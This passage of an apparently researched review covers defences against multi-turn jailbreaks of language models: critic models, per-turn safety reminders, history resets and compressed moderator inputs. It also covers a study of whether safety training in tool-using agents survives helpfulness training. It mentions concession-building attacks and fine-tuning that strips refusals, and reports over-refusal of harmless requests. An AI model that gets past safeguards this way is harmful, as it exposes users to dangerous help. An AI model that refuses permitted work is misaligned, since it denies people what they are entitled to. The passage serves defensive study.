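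Belaire and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.4-mini with a critic based on a much older 7-billion-parameter model. The share of attacks GPT-5.4-mini resisted rose from 45.9% to 75.5% on medical conversations and from 48.3% to 71.3% on general ones. It still completed 96.2% of harmless medical requests, down from 99.0%, and nearly all harmless general ones. Giving it more time to reason, without the critic, helped only slightly. The main drawback is the extra computing, since the assistant has to write several guesses and several replies at every turn.

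### Reminders, shorter histories and resets

Software could also repeat the safety rules before each reply. Ma and colleagues tested a similar measure without any training. They instructed the models to assess the user's intention at every turn, and safe replies rose from 59.9% to 66.3% for Llama and from 46.1% to 71.8% for Qwen. Qwen also refused 14.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 7.2%. Such an instruction is easy to add but much less effective than the full training. It also changes the format of the reply, so the results do not show what repeating a list of rules would do.

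Shortening the history removes earlier concessions that might influence the next reply. In the experiment that replaced an assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", the final answers improved slightly on average but got worse on programming tasks, which suggests that shortening can also remove useful information. A full reset removes even more, including safety details such as the raw chicken on the cutting board.

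A reset can also remove the evidence of a harmful purpose. In the bank conversation, it would leave the assistant with only a family quiz. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which pairs safe and unsafe conversations about the same image, describes models that refuse a plainly unsafe message but treat the follow-ups as ordinary sports-science questions. Those models needed to use more of the history.

Developers could instead shorten only what a moderator reads. *Defensive M2S* (2026) proposes training moderators on compressed conversations, and suggests this may keep the signs of danger while removing words that merely sound harmful. The assistant would keep the full history, so a compression error would not make it lose what an honest user had said, though the moderator could still miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

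### Safety training that survived

Safety training on dialogues helps little if later training undoes it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether safety training lasts through later training for helpfulness in agents that carry out tasks over several steps. The 144 tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and a safe agent must avoid deleting important ones.

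Four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did badly at first because they tended to act before gathering enough information. Plaut trained them with DPO to prefer safe behaviour, then trained them again to prefer helpful behaviour. He measured how much safety remained with

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

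For example, scores of 1.84, 1.0 and 2.0 would give a result of 84%, which was also the actual average. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. Different models judged the training examples and the final behaviour, so the agents had not simply learned to score well with one judge.

This result differs from the experiments in which 100 harmless examples undid most of a model's refusals, possibly because the two involve different kinds of safety. Plaut's agents mostly had to check facts or ask before acting, which can also help them complete a task. He suggests that safe behaviour may already have been close to the best nearby strategy for helpfulness. Refusing harmful requests, however, does not help a model answer school mathematics questions. Zhan and colleagues' search agents, which became more harmful when trained only for accuracy, also received harmful requests.

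The training method may matter too. DPO discourages large changes to the model that each stage starts from, and the second stage started from the safety-trained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers usually has no such constraint.

Although their safety persisted, the agents trained for safety first ended up less helpful than those trained only for helpfulness. Across all the training orders, safer models were less helpful, and differences in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once did not avoid this tradeoff, even though some training examples were both safe and helpful, for instance by gathering information and then offering the user clear options.

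Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning Plaut's safety-trained agents on school mathematics, with and without DPO's restraint, and testing them on both risky tasks and harmful requests. Fine-tuning models trained with MTSA or ShallowDefend in the same way would show whether refusals learned from whole conversations last longer than those learned from single requests.
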